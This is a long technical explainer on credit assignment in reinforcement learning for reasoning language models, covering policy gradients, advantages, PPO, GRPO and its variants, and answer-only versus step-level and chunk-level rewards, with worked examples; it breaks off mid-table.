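# Credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language and vision reasoning: answer-only, step-level and chunk-level rewards

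## Rewards, advantages and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a number called the reward scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Credit assignment is the part of training that works out how much each action contributed to the result. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain that this is difficult because an action may affect the reward only after a long delay, with many other actions in between. Pignatelli, Ferret and van Hasselt (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome.

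The credit assignment problem is acute for language models that reason in text. These models write out their working before answering, and developers often train them by checking only the answer. For mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a reward of 1 when the final answer matches the reference and 0 when it does not. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, gives the typical length of the working as about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. A single reward can therefore cover thousands of small decisions, even though some helped, some did harm and many made no difference.

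Developers can reward the answer alone, every step of the reasoning, or chunks of several steps. All three options use the same small piece of mathematics.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards, and text generation fits that description closely. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. (For a vision-language model, the prompt includes an image.) The action is the next token. The next state is the old state with that token added to the end, so the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. The reward is typically zero until the text is complete.

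The model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta$, which gives a probability to each possible next token, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. A response is the full text the model writes for one problem, including both the reasoning and the answer. Many papers call this a "trajectory". A rollout is one sampled response, or one sampled continuation of a partial response.

Training aims to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$ over the responses the policy produces. That average is a sum over all possible responses, each one's probability times its reward, and nobody can enumerate it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way round this. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is itself an average over responses, which sampling can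 estimate. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets a term of its own. The result is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the text up to position $t$ and $a_t$ is the token that follows. The gradient factor is the change in parameters that would make $a_t$ more likely after $s_t$. The factor $A$ is a number whose sign determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, with positive values making it more likely, and whose magnitude scales the update. Credit assignment for language models is the problem of choosing $A$.

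The simplest choice is the final reward $R$, the same for every token. This is correct on average but very noisy. A better choice subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward expected from the current state. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, showed that any function of the state can serve as a baseline without changing the expected gradient. This holds because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so a term that is the same for every token cancels out on average. The baseline does change how much the gradient estimate varies from sample to sample (its variance), and the change can be large.

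### Value and advantage

The natural baseline is the value of the state, $V(s)$, which is the expected final reward if the policy continues from there. With a reward of 1 or 0, the value is the probability that the model will get the problem right from that point. The advantage of a token is the expected final reward after the model writes that token, minus the value of the state before it. It measures how much better or worse the token is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. According to Schulman and colleagues, weighting the policy gradient by the advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance.

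In text generation the advantage takes an especially simple form. Adding a token leads with certainty to one particular longer text, so the expected reward after writing the token is just the value of that longer text. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, write the advantage as

$$A(s_t,a_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is normally 1 for language models, and the reward $r_t$ is zero except at the end. The advantage of each step before the last is therefore the value after the step minus the value before it.

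The advantages of the tokens in a passage of any length likewise add up to the value after the passage minus the value before it, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. At the end of the response nothing is left to predict, so the final reward replaces the last value. The advantages over a whole response therefore always add up to the final reward minus the starting value, however the response is divided.

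Suppose a model must find how many divisors of 360 are multiples of 6. The correct answer is 12, but the model writes a five-step solution that ends with a wrong answer. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Content | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The question | 0.40 | |
| 1 | Restates the question | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | Notices that each such divisor is 6 times a divisor of 60 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
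| 3 | Factorises 60 as 2² × 3 × 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | Overlooks the factor 5 and counts 3 × 2 = 6 divisors | 0.10 | −0.70 |
| 5 | Gives 6 as the answer | 0 | −0.10 |

The advantages sum to −0.40, which is the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.40. Step 2 introduces the idea that solves the problem and doubles the chance of success. Step 4 abandons that idea, but the chance is still 0.10 because the model might go back and correct the mistake. Step 5 rules out that correction, and the chance falls to 0. Steps 1 and 3 are correct but don't change the chance of success. Such steps seem to be common. When Kazemnejad and colleagues estimated step advantages on part of MATH, a collection of competition problems, most were at or near zero.

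The value of a partial solution depends on the policy that continues it. A stronger model might start this problem at 0.95, in which case step 2 could add at most 0.05, and it might recover from the slip in step 4 half the time. A step's advantage therefore depends on both the step and the policy, and it shifts as training changes the policy. Zhang notes more generally that a different continuation policy, or a different alternative for comparison, defines a different quantity, though papers tend to call all of them "credit".

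### The critic, and why GRPO dropped it

The true values are unknown, so training must estimate them. The classical solution is a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from the partial text. The critic trains alongside the policy, minimising the squared error between its predictions and the actual rewards.

For years the usual algorithm with a critic was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for simulated robots and video games. PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates, and this is risky because the policy drifts away from the one that produced the samples. The algorithm therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability at sampling time, and maximises

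$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with positive advantage by more than 20 per cent does not increase the objective further, and neither does lowering the probability of a token with negative advantage by more than 20 per cent. Changes that reduce the objective still count in full. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the clipped objective with this setting averaged 0.82, and the same objective without clipping or any other constraint averaged −0.39.

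PPO normally turns the critic's predictions into advantages using generalized advantage estimation (Schulman et al., 2015), which sums the changes in predicted value from the current token onwards, weighting a change $l$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^l$ (with $\gamma = 1$). At $\lambda = 0$, only the immediate change counts, so the variance is low but every error in the critic's predictions carries over into the advantages. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the current predicted value, which is noisy but unbiased even when the critic is poor.

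The value of $\lambda$ considerably changes the credit each step receives. If each step of the divisor problem is a single action and PPO has a perfect critic, the five steps receive 0, +0.40, 0, −0.70 and −0.10 at $\lambda = 0$, as in the table. At $\lambda = 1$ they receive −0.40, −0.40, −0.80, −0.80 and −0.10. The good idea in step 2 is now penalized because the one continuation the model wrote failed.

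Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, has no critic. It samples several responses to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. It keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, so Shen and colleagues describe it as a substitution on the reward side only. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for removing the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It must also predict the final reward from a partial response, which is very hard because a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier.

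This went against the advice of Sutton and colleagues, who wrote in 2000 that learning a value function to reduce variance "appears to be essential for rapid learning". Direct comparisons since then have had mixed results. DeepSeek's researchers trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH and found that PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$, the default in most open-source implementations, did considerably worse than GRPO, but that PPO with $\lambda = 1$ nearly matched it. Some groups trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results preferred PPO. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of those attempts, reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found plain PPO stable and robust, and that the Logic-RL project found it significantly better than GRPO. Both projects used $\lambda = 1$.

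$\lambda$ probably matters so much here because responses are long. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change 100 tokens ahead has a weight of about 0.006. In a response of several thousand tokens, the final reward therefore has almost no direct effect on the advantages of early tokens, which depend almost wholly on the critic's predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic supplies only a baseline. PPO's good results at that setting are thus evidence that a learned baseline can help, but rather weak evidence that the critic can tell a good step from a bad one.

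### Three places to put the reward

An outcome reward, or answer-only reward, depends only on the final answer. A process reward scores an intermediate part of the reasoning. In step-level training, that part is a step, which is one line or sentence-sized move. In chunk-level training, it is a chunk (also called a "segment"), which is a run of consecutive tokens or steps that share one score. The next table shows the advantage that each reward placement would give to the steps of the divisor problem if every estimate were perfect. It includes two ways of cutting the solution into chunks.

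| Step | Answer only | Every step | Chunks 1–3 and 4–5 | Chunks 1, 2–4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| 5 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.80 | −0.10 |

The answer-only reward penalizes every token in the response equally, including both the insight in step 2 and the slip in step 4. The figure assumes a baseline equal to the true starting value, which GRPO estimates with a group average before rescaling the result. Step-level rewards separate the insight from the slip. How well chunk-level rewards do this depends on where the chunks begin and end. A break between steps 3 and 4 works nearly as well as step-level rewards with two numbers instead of five, although the restatement in step 1 now also gets positive credit. If a chunk instead runs from step 2 to step 4,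 the insight is penalized along with the slip. The chunk credits add up to the same total in both cases.

Given enough samples, averaging the answer-only reward gives the right credit for every step. Of the model's possible continuations after step 2, four in five end correctly and earn 1 − 0.40 = +0.60, and one in five ends wrongly and earns −0.40. The average is +0.40, which is the advantage of step 2. But training never samples that many continuations of one partial solution. It uses a handful of responses per problem, each worded differently, and the sign can be wrong in any one of them. The definition from Pignatelli and colleagues rightly emphasizes this limit with the phrase "finite amount of experience". The reason to use finer rewards is to reduce this noise, which works only if the finer scores are accurate enough to remove more error than they add.

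### Where a score comes from and what it is attached to

Discussions of step-level rewards often conflate the source of the score with its granularity, which is the size of the unit that receives its own advantage (a token, a step, a chunk or the whole response). Zhang sorts the literature by source and granularity as independent axes, and Yang and colleagues similarly classify rewards first by source, then by whether they apply to outcomes or to steps.

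The three main sources of feedback for reasoning are verifiers, trained judges and sampling. A verifier is a program or rule that checks a final answer against a reference. A trained judge is a model that has learned from labelled examples to predict scores, and it is called a process reward model (PRM) when it scores individual steps. Sampling directly estimates the value of a given point in a solution by having the policy finish the solution from there several times and counting how often it succeeds. Something must still check the final answers, usually a verifier, so an estimate for a single step can depend entirely on answer checking.

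The sources can be combined fairly freely with the unit sizes. A trained judge can score a whole response, as when chat assistants are trained on human preferences, or each line. A critic is also a trained predictor, and it gives every token a separate advantage even when only the final answer is rewarded. The place where the reward arrives can therefore differ from the unit that gets its own advantage. Kazemnejad and colleagues estimate values by sampling and could in principle do so at every token, but to save computation they compute one advantage per reasoning step and apply it to all the step's tokens.

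Scores for the same unit can also mean different things if they come from different sources. A judge trained to mark steps as correct or incorrect might give the divisor solution 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Exact sampling would give the changes in value: 0, +0.40, 0, −0.70, −0.10. The judge scores the restatement in step 1 as highly as the insight in step 2 because both are correct, whereas sampling gives the restatement 0 because it does not change the value. It is unclear how the judge should score step 5, which follows faithfully from a wrong premise. Zhang regards process reward models as a form of credit assignment, but warns that the scores of judges and critics remain proxies until someone calibrates them against real continuations or interventions.

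Unit size and reward source are easy to confound in experiments. If a system with a step-level judge beats one with an answer-only verifier, the gain may come from the smaller unit, the extra information in the judge's training labels, or both. To isolate the effect of unit size, an experimenter has to keep the reward source fixed and vary only how the response is divided.

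## Answer-only rewards: how GRPO spreads one score over a whole response

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. With an answer-only reward, one round of it goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same problem. DeepSeek used 64, each at most 1,024 tokens long.
2. A verifier gives each response a reward $R_i$ of 1 or 0. (DeepSeekMath itself took its scores from a trained reward model.)
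3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each $R_i$ and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Every token in response $i$ takes the result as its advantage.
5. The update applies PPO's clipped objective, averaging over the tokens of each response and then over the group.

In symbols, with $|o_i|$ for the number of tokens in response $i$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

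$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)\Big]$$

The original objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) drops this penalty, arguing that it serves to keep the policy where a trained reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves. Clipping matters only when training reuses its samples for further updates. With a single update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath, every ratio $\rho$ is still 1, so clipping has no effect.

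Suppose the policy writes five solutions to the divisor problem and two of them reach 12. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Each token of a correct solution gets (1 − 0.40)/0.49 = +1.22, and each token of a wrong one gets (0 − 0.40)/0.49 = −0.82.

The five-step solution from the last section is one of the three failures, so the insight in step 2 and the mistake in step 4 both get −0.82. Every step of a correct solution gets +1.22, including detours, even if the reasoning is invalid and the answer is right by luck.

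### Right on average, noisy every time

Answer-only credit averages out to the right value for every step given enough samples, even though penalizing step 2 looks like a mistake. This also holds for GRPO if we remove its divisions by standard deviation and length.

The group mean complicates this a little, because it includes the response's own reward, and a proper baseline must not depend on the tokens it is judging. A line of algebra settles the matter:

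$$R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)=\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)\big(R_i-\text{mean of the other rewards}\big)$$

The other rewards are independent of response $i$, so their mean is a valid baseline. The whole expression therefore gives the true policy gradient multiplied by a constant, which is 0.8 for a group of five and 0.98 for a group of 64. A slightly larger learning rate compensates for this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* likewise concludes that GRPO without its two divisions is the ordinary policy gradient with an unbiased baseline.

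The weakness is that these advantage estimates have high variance. Step 1 has a true advantage of 0, but in any one response its tokens get +0.60 with probability 0.4 or −0.40 with probability 0.6. These values average to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.49, which is larger than step 2's true advantage of +0.40. Averaging over 24 responses that share the same text up to that point would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, but few responses in a group share their text that exactly, and a long response contains thousands of tokens that matter as little as those of step 1.

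Shen and colleagues derive the classical "reward-to-go" rule, which makes credit less noisy by crediting an action only with the rewards that arrive after it, since it cannot have influenced earlier ones. The rule doesn't help with an answer-only reward, which arrives after the last token, because there are no earlier rewards to exclude.

GRPO presumably works despite giving every step the same score because it trains on so many responses. DeepSeek drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each one it used, and useful steps recur across problems while the noise does not. The model's accuracy rose from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent on MATH and from 82.9 to 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Penalizing wrong responses seems to help, even though the penalties also fall on good steps. In a comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a method that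 trains only on the policy's own correct responses. GRPO also used graded scores from a reward model in that comparison, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

### Groups that teach nothing

If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With groups of five, a problem that the policy solves 95 per cent of the time produces no signal in 77 per cent of groups, and one that it solves 1 per cent of the time produces none in 95 per cent. Groups of 64 reduce these figures to 4 and 53 per cent, but require nearly thirteen times as many samples.

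The empty groups also shrink the batch gradient and make it more sensitive to noise, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains. The problem can be severe when nobody has selected the questions for difficulty. In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes its own questions about long documents and answers each one several times, a few samples at a time. The system keeps a question once it has drawn both a right and a wrong answer, and discards it if the first several answers are all right or all wrong. It kept 13.1 per cent of the questions written by Qwen3-8B and 17.7 per cent of those written by Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Some of the discarded questions were not worth keeping, since those that the model always failed were often defective, for instance because two documents gave conflicting values for the same fact.

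Uniform groups can do harm when the reward has more than one part. Many systems add a small bonus for brevity or correct formatting. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when every answer in a group is right, or every answer is wrong, only the bonus varies, so it determines the advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these small differences. Say five wrong responses earn brevity bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. Their standard deviation is only 0.014, so the shortest wrong response gets an advantage of +1.41, more than a correct response got in the divisor example. For this reason, EFRame's training used plain right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

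*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system built on GRPO, excludes uniform groups. It keeps a group only if the number of correct responses is above 0 and below $G$, and samples more problems to replace the groups it drops. This "dynamic sampling" ensures that every group in the batch provides a learning signal, but *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that the extra generation requires more computation. Dynamic sampling also discards all-wrong groups in which some responses got much further than others, because an answer-only reward gives all of those responses the same score.

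### What the two divisions do

GRPO divides by the length of the response and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Neither division is part of the policy gradient, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* analyses both.

Dividing by length spreads a response's advantage over its tokens. With an advantage of −0.82, each token of a 1,000-token failure carries a weight of −0.00082, and each token of a 10,000-token failure carries a tenth of that. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones, while among correct answers the short ones are reinforced more. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) identifies the same bias and traces it largely to training on wrong responses. In its experiments, a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than when trained on correct ones alone.

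The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning alone, grew steadily longer during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that part of this growth may come from the bias, though many people took the longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. The paper proposes Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), which no longer divides by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of the response length.

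The test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, on questions from MATH. Responses grew longer as the reward rose under both algorithms. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO also produced substantially shorter wrong answers on five benchmarks while maintaining accuracy. Some of the lengthening therefore seems to accompany real improvement, but GRPO adds extra length that does not.

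PPO has the same problem in practice. Its formula doesn't divide by response length, but all five open-source implementations the paper checked did, including the Open-Reasoner-Zero project's. Comparisons of PPO and GRPO that rely on such code therefore don't test the effect of this difference between their formulas.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each problem counts. With right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are correct. It is largest at $p=0.5$ and small for problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. If only one response in a group of 64 is correct, it gets an advantage of +7.94. If half are correct, each correct one gets +1.

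*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates the effect on a realistic mix of problems. In large groups, a problem's share of the gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and to $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO, where $p$ is the problem's success rate. For the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math collection, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rates, very easy and very hard problems together account for 24.7 per cent of the gradient under GRPO and 13.9 per cent under Dr. GRPO. Medium problems account for 17.5 per cent under GRPO and 22.8 per cent under Dr. GRPO. These figures assume fixed success rates, but in a real run the rates change as the policy learns.

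Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. Dividing the gradient of $p$ by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, so in large groups GRPO maximises the average of that quantity over problems, while Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate. Someone who cares most about problems at the edge of the model's ability might prefer GRPO's objective. In either case, the division doesn't change how credit is divided among the tokens of a response, because it multiplies all their advantages by the same positive factor.

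### DAPO and the loss of diversity

GRPO learns by comparing responses to the same problem, so it needs them to differ. Training tends to make them more alike, because the policy puts more and more probability on what has worked. Researchers call the extreme case entropy collapse, where entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists it among the main defects of plain GRPO. Once the responses to a problem are nearly identical, they usually get the same reward, and the problem stops contributing to training.

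Clipping contributes to the collapse. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to about 0.012 before further increases stop improving the objective, while a token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1. Rare tokens therefore become more likely only slowly, even when they lead to correct answers. DAPO uses separate lower and upper limits and raises the upper one, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase further.

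DAPO's other changes concern length. It averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so a token in a long response counts as much as a token in a short one, and it adds a penalty for overlong responses. *Learning from Hard Prompts* reports that weighting tokens equally also prevents an unhealthy rise in entropy.

| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus group mean | Divided by standard deviation | Left as it is | Divided by standard deviation |
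| Averaging over tokens | Within each response, then over the group | Sum divided by a constant | Over all tokens in the group |
| Clipping limits | Symmetric | Symmetric | Higher upper limit |
| All-right or all-wrong groups | Kept, with zero advantage | Kept, with zero advantage | Excluded |
| Overlong responses | No special treatment | No special treatment | Extra penalty |

An early result suggests how the loss of diversity might hurt a model. *DeepSeekMath* compared its model before and after GRPO by sampling $K$ answers to each question. After training, the majority answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the $K$ answers was right did not improve. DeepSeek concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, without improving its underlying ability. It suspected that its narrow question set and simple sampling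 were partly responsible, so the result may reflect that training run more than answer-only rewards in general.

Dr. GRPO and DAPO change how much a response counts, or whether it counts at all, but all tokens in a response still share one advantage. None of these changes can therefore give step 2 different credit from step 4.

### Hidden step rewards in shared openings

GRPO's credit is finer than it looks when responses to the same problem begin with the same words, as they sometimes do. If three responses share an opening, each token in it follows the same text in all three, so the three updates for that token lie along the same direction and differ only in their advantages. Adding these updates gives the same result as giving each response the average of the three advantages at those positions.

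Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, turn this observation into a theorem. They take every set $\lambda$ of responses in a group that agree up to some token. Each set defines a step, which is the stretch of text its members share beyond what they already share with a larger set. The reward for the step is the mean final reward of the set, and its advantage is

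$$A(\lambda)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}(R_\lambda)-\mathrm{mean}(R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_G)}$$

where $R_\lambda$ are the rewards in the set and $R_G$ those in the whole group. The theorem states that replacing each response's single advantage with these step advantages leaves the GRPO objective exactly as it was.

The proof assumes DAPO's averaging over all tokens and a single update per batch. GRPO's original division by length would weight the same shared token differently in a long response and a short one. A single update keeps the probability ratios at 1, so clipping never takes effect. If it did, averaging the advantages first would no longer give the same answer, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently.

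Their toy example has six responses, in which letters stand for tokens. Responses 3, 4 and 5 begin with JKL, and responses 4 and 5 continue with NQ. Response 3 earns 1, responses 4 and 5 earn 0, and the other three earn 0.5 each, so the group mean is 0.42. Following Sullivan and Koller, the advantages below use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$.

| Piece of text | Mean reward of the responses that contain it | Advantage |
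|---|---|---|
| JKL (responses 3, 4 and 5) | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| NQ (responses 4 and 5) | 0 | −1.11 |
| Rest of response 3 | 1 | +1.55 |
| Endings of responses 4 and 5 | 0 | −1.11 |
| All of responses 1, 2 and 6 | 0.5 | +0.22 |

The mean reward of the responses that continue from JKL is a sampling estimate of the value at that point. Kazemnejad and colleagues generate extra continuations to get this kind of estimate, but GRPO gets it without them wherever responses happen to share a prefix.

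How much this matters depends on how often responses in a group overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems and examined every group. At a group size of six, all but 12 of 6,700 groups had some overlap, and at a group size of 36, all 1,100 did. They take this as a reason to doubt that GRPO needs separate step rewards.

The counts don't fully support that conclusion. A group passes the test if any two of its responses share even their first token, and solutions to mathematics problems often open with stock phrases. After the responses diverge, the hidden step reward for each is just its own final reward. Long responses diverge quickly. If two responses had a 95 per cent chance of choosing the same token at each position, the chance that they still matched after 100 tokens would be 0.6 per cent. The tokens must also match exactly, so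 two solutions that reach the same insight in different words don't count as sharing a step. If the five solutions to the divisor problem diverge while restating the problem, steps 2 and 4 of the failed one both get −0.82, regardless of the theorem.

Even complete overlap would not reproduce the step advantages of the last section, because the hidden advantage compares a point in the solution with the start of the response, while a true step advantage compares it with the point just before. With perfect estimates and no division by the standard deviation, the neutral step 3 would get +0.40, since the solution's value is still 0.40 higher than at the start. This extra 0.40 doesn't change the average update, because every token the policy could have written there gets it too, but it adds more noise.

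### The defect and λ-GRPO

Sullivan and Koller also argue that the hidden step rewards are faulty. A step that three responses share enters the sum three times, so its update is three times as large. If the advantage is positive, the policy shifts quickly towards a common opening and explores less. If it is negative, as for JKL, the policy shifts away from an opening that also leads to the best response in the group. Their fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of responses that share the step, so each step counts once.

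The original weighting is correct for the policy gradient, because an opening that the policy writes three times as often should count three times as much in an average over its responses. If JKL leads to below-average rewards overall, writing it less often raises the expected reward, even though the best response starts there. Dividing by the count gives more weight to rare openings, but the gradient estimate is then no longer right on average. Experiments are needed to tell whether the change is worthwhile.

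In a small test, Sullivan and Koller trained GPT-2, an old, small language model, to find one target path through a binary tree. λ-GRPO settled on the target more often than GRPO in all six settings, each run with five random seeds. In the setting they examined most closely, the models trained with GRPO found the target early but failed to exploit it, while only one of the five λ-GRPO runs failed entirely. Sullivan and Koller then trained two language models on mathematics problems, with and without the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent.

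| Model | Drift penalty | Before training | GRPO | λ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | No | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Yes | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

λ-GRPO did better in 15 of the 20 individual comparisons, and it reached its best validation accuracy in less than half as many training steps on average. The evidence is encouraging but thin. On AIME24, a small set of competition problems, the stated uncertainty for the Qwen model is about 9 percentage points either way, which is as large as most of the gaps there. The largest average gain came in the run where GRPO left the model worse than before training, so the baseline was a weak one. Both models are very small, and Sullivan and Koller themselves say that the method only lessens the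 tendency to abandon good openings.

### How often the shared score has the wrong sign

The divisor problem was invented, but Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *FORKGRPO*, measured how common its pattern is in real responses while developing a chunk-level method. Their model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, is a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the masked positions. During training they made it do so from left to right, so the sampling resembled that of an ordinary language model. For each problem they sampled eight responses and chose one as a reference. They cut the reference at three points, sampled eight continuations from each, and compared the average reward from one point to the next.

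Over the first 10 training steps on GSM8K, between 8 and 38 per cent of the segments in failed responses raised the estimated chance of success. GRPO would penalize all of these segments, just as it penalizes step 2.

Sampling error accounts for some of these cases. When Jia and colleagues checked their estimates against estimates from 32 continuations, the sign of the change agreed 92.3 per cent of the time with eight continuations and 74.4 per cent of the time with two. The first segment also looks more helpful than it was, because the failed reference is one of the eight responses used for the starting estimate and pulls that estimate down. The 8 per cent at the bottom of the range could be mostly noise, but 38 per cent is too high to dismiss so easily. The responses were also only 256 tokens long. Longer responses have room for more useful steps before the error that ruins the answer,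 so the share might well be higher in the models that most people train, but this experiment can't show whether it is.

In the same data, 3 to 17 per cent of reference responses with a GRPO advantage close to zero contained at least one segment that changed the estimated chance of success. Dynamic sampling would discard the groups these responses came from because they produce no signal.

Harmful segments in successful responses were rarer, at 1 to 5 per cent. That figure counts only segments that made a correct answer less likely, so it leaves out faulty reasoning that still reaches the correct answer.

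## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the full reward to a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. In the divisor problem, where the answer is 12, a model could count the 24 divisors of 360 and guess that half of them are multiples of 6. This is true for 360, but for 180, which has 18 divisors, the same guess gives 9 instead of the correct 8. The model could also treat 15 as a prime, count only 6 divisors of 60, and then double the count because "divisors come in pairs", so that the two errors cancel. Or it could guess that the answer is 12, list divisors until it has 12 of them, and present the list as a derivation without checking for more.

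### How a flawed method gains probability

Answer-only rewards reinforce a flawed method when it succeeds more often than the policy's other attempts. An occasional lucky guess does little harm, because a guessing strategy that usually fails has a negative advantage on average.

Suppose half of the responses to a problem use a flawed method that gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. The other half attempt a valid derivation, but the model completes it correctly only 20 per cent of the time and otherwise gets a wrong answer. The group average is 40 per cent and the standard deviation is 0.49, as in the last section, so the average advantages are:

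- Flawed method: (0.60 − 0.40)/0.49 = +0.41
- Valid derivation: (0.20 − 0.40)/0.49 = −0.41

Training therefore makes the flawed method more likely and the valid one less likely. More samples would not help, because the flawed method earns more reward on average. Scoring individual steps or chunks would not help either if the scores still came from checking answers, because choosing the flawed method raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.60, a true advantage of +0.20. Correcting the problem requires a source of feedback other than answer checking.

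The flawed method starts to lose probability only when the group average passes 60 per cent. For that to happen, the valid derivation must succeed more than 60 per cent of the time, and by then the policy may rarely attempt it.

### The first comparison, in 2022

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. For outcome feedback, the model started from five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and trained on those with the right final answer. For process feedback, it learned to imitate the dataset's human-written step-by-step solutions.

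The study also used two reward models that score a solution after each step. One was trained on labels showing whether the final answer was right, the other on human judgements of whether the steps so far were correct. At test time the policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. Human raters then checked solutions with correct answers for mistakes. The reasoning error below is the percentage of these correct-answer solutions with at least one wrong step.

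| Training | Selection at test time | Final-answer error (%) | Reasoning error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
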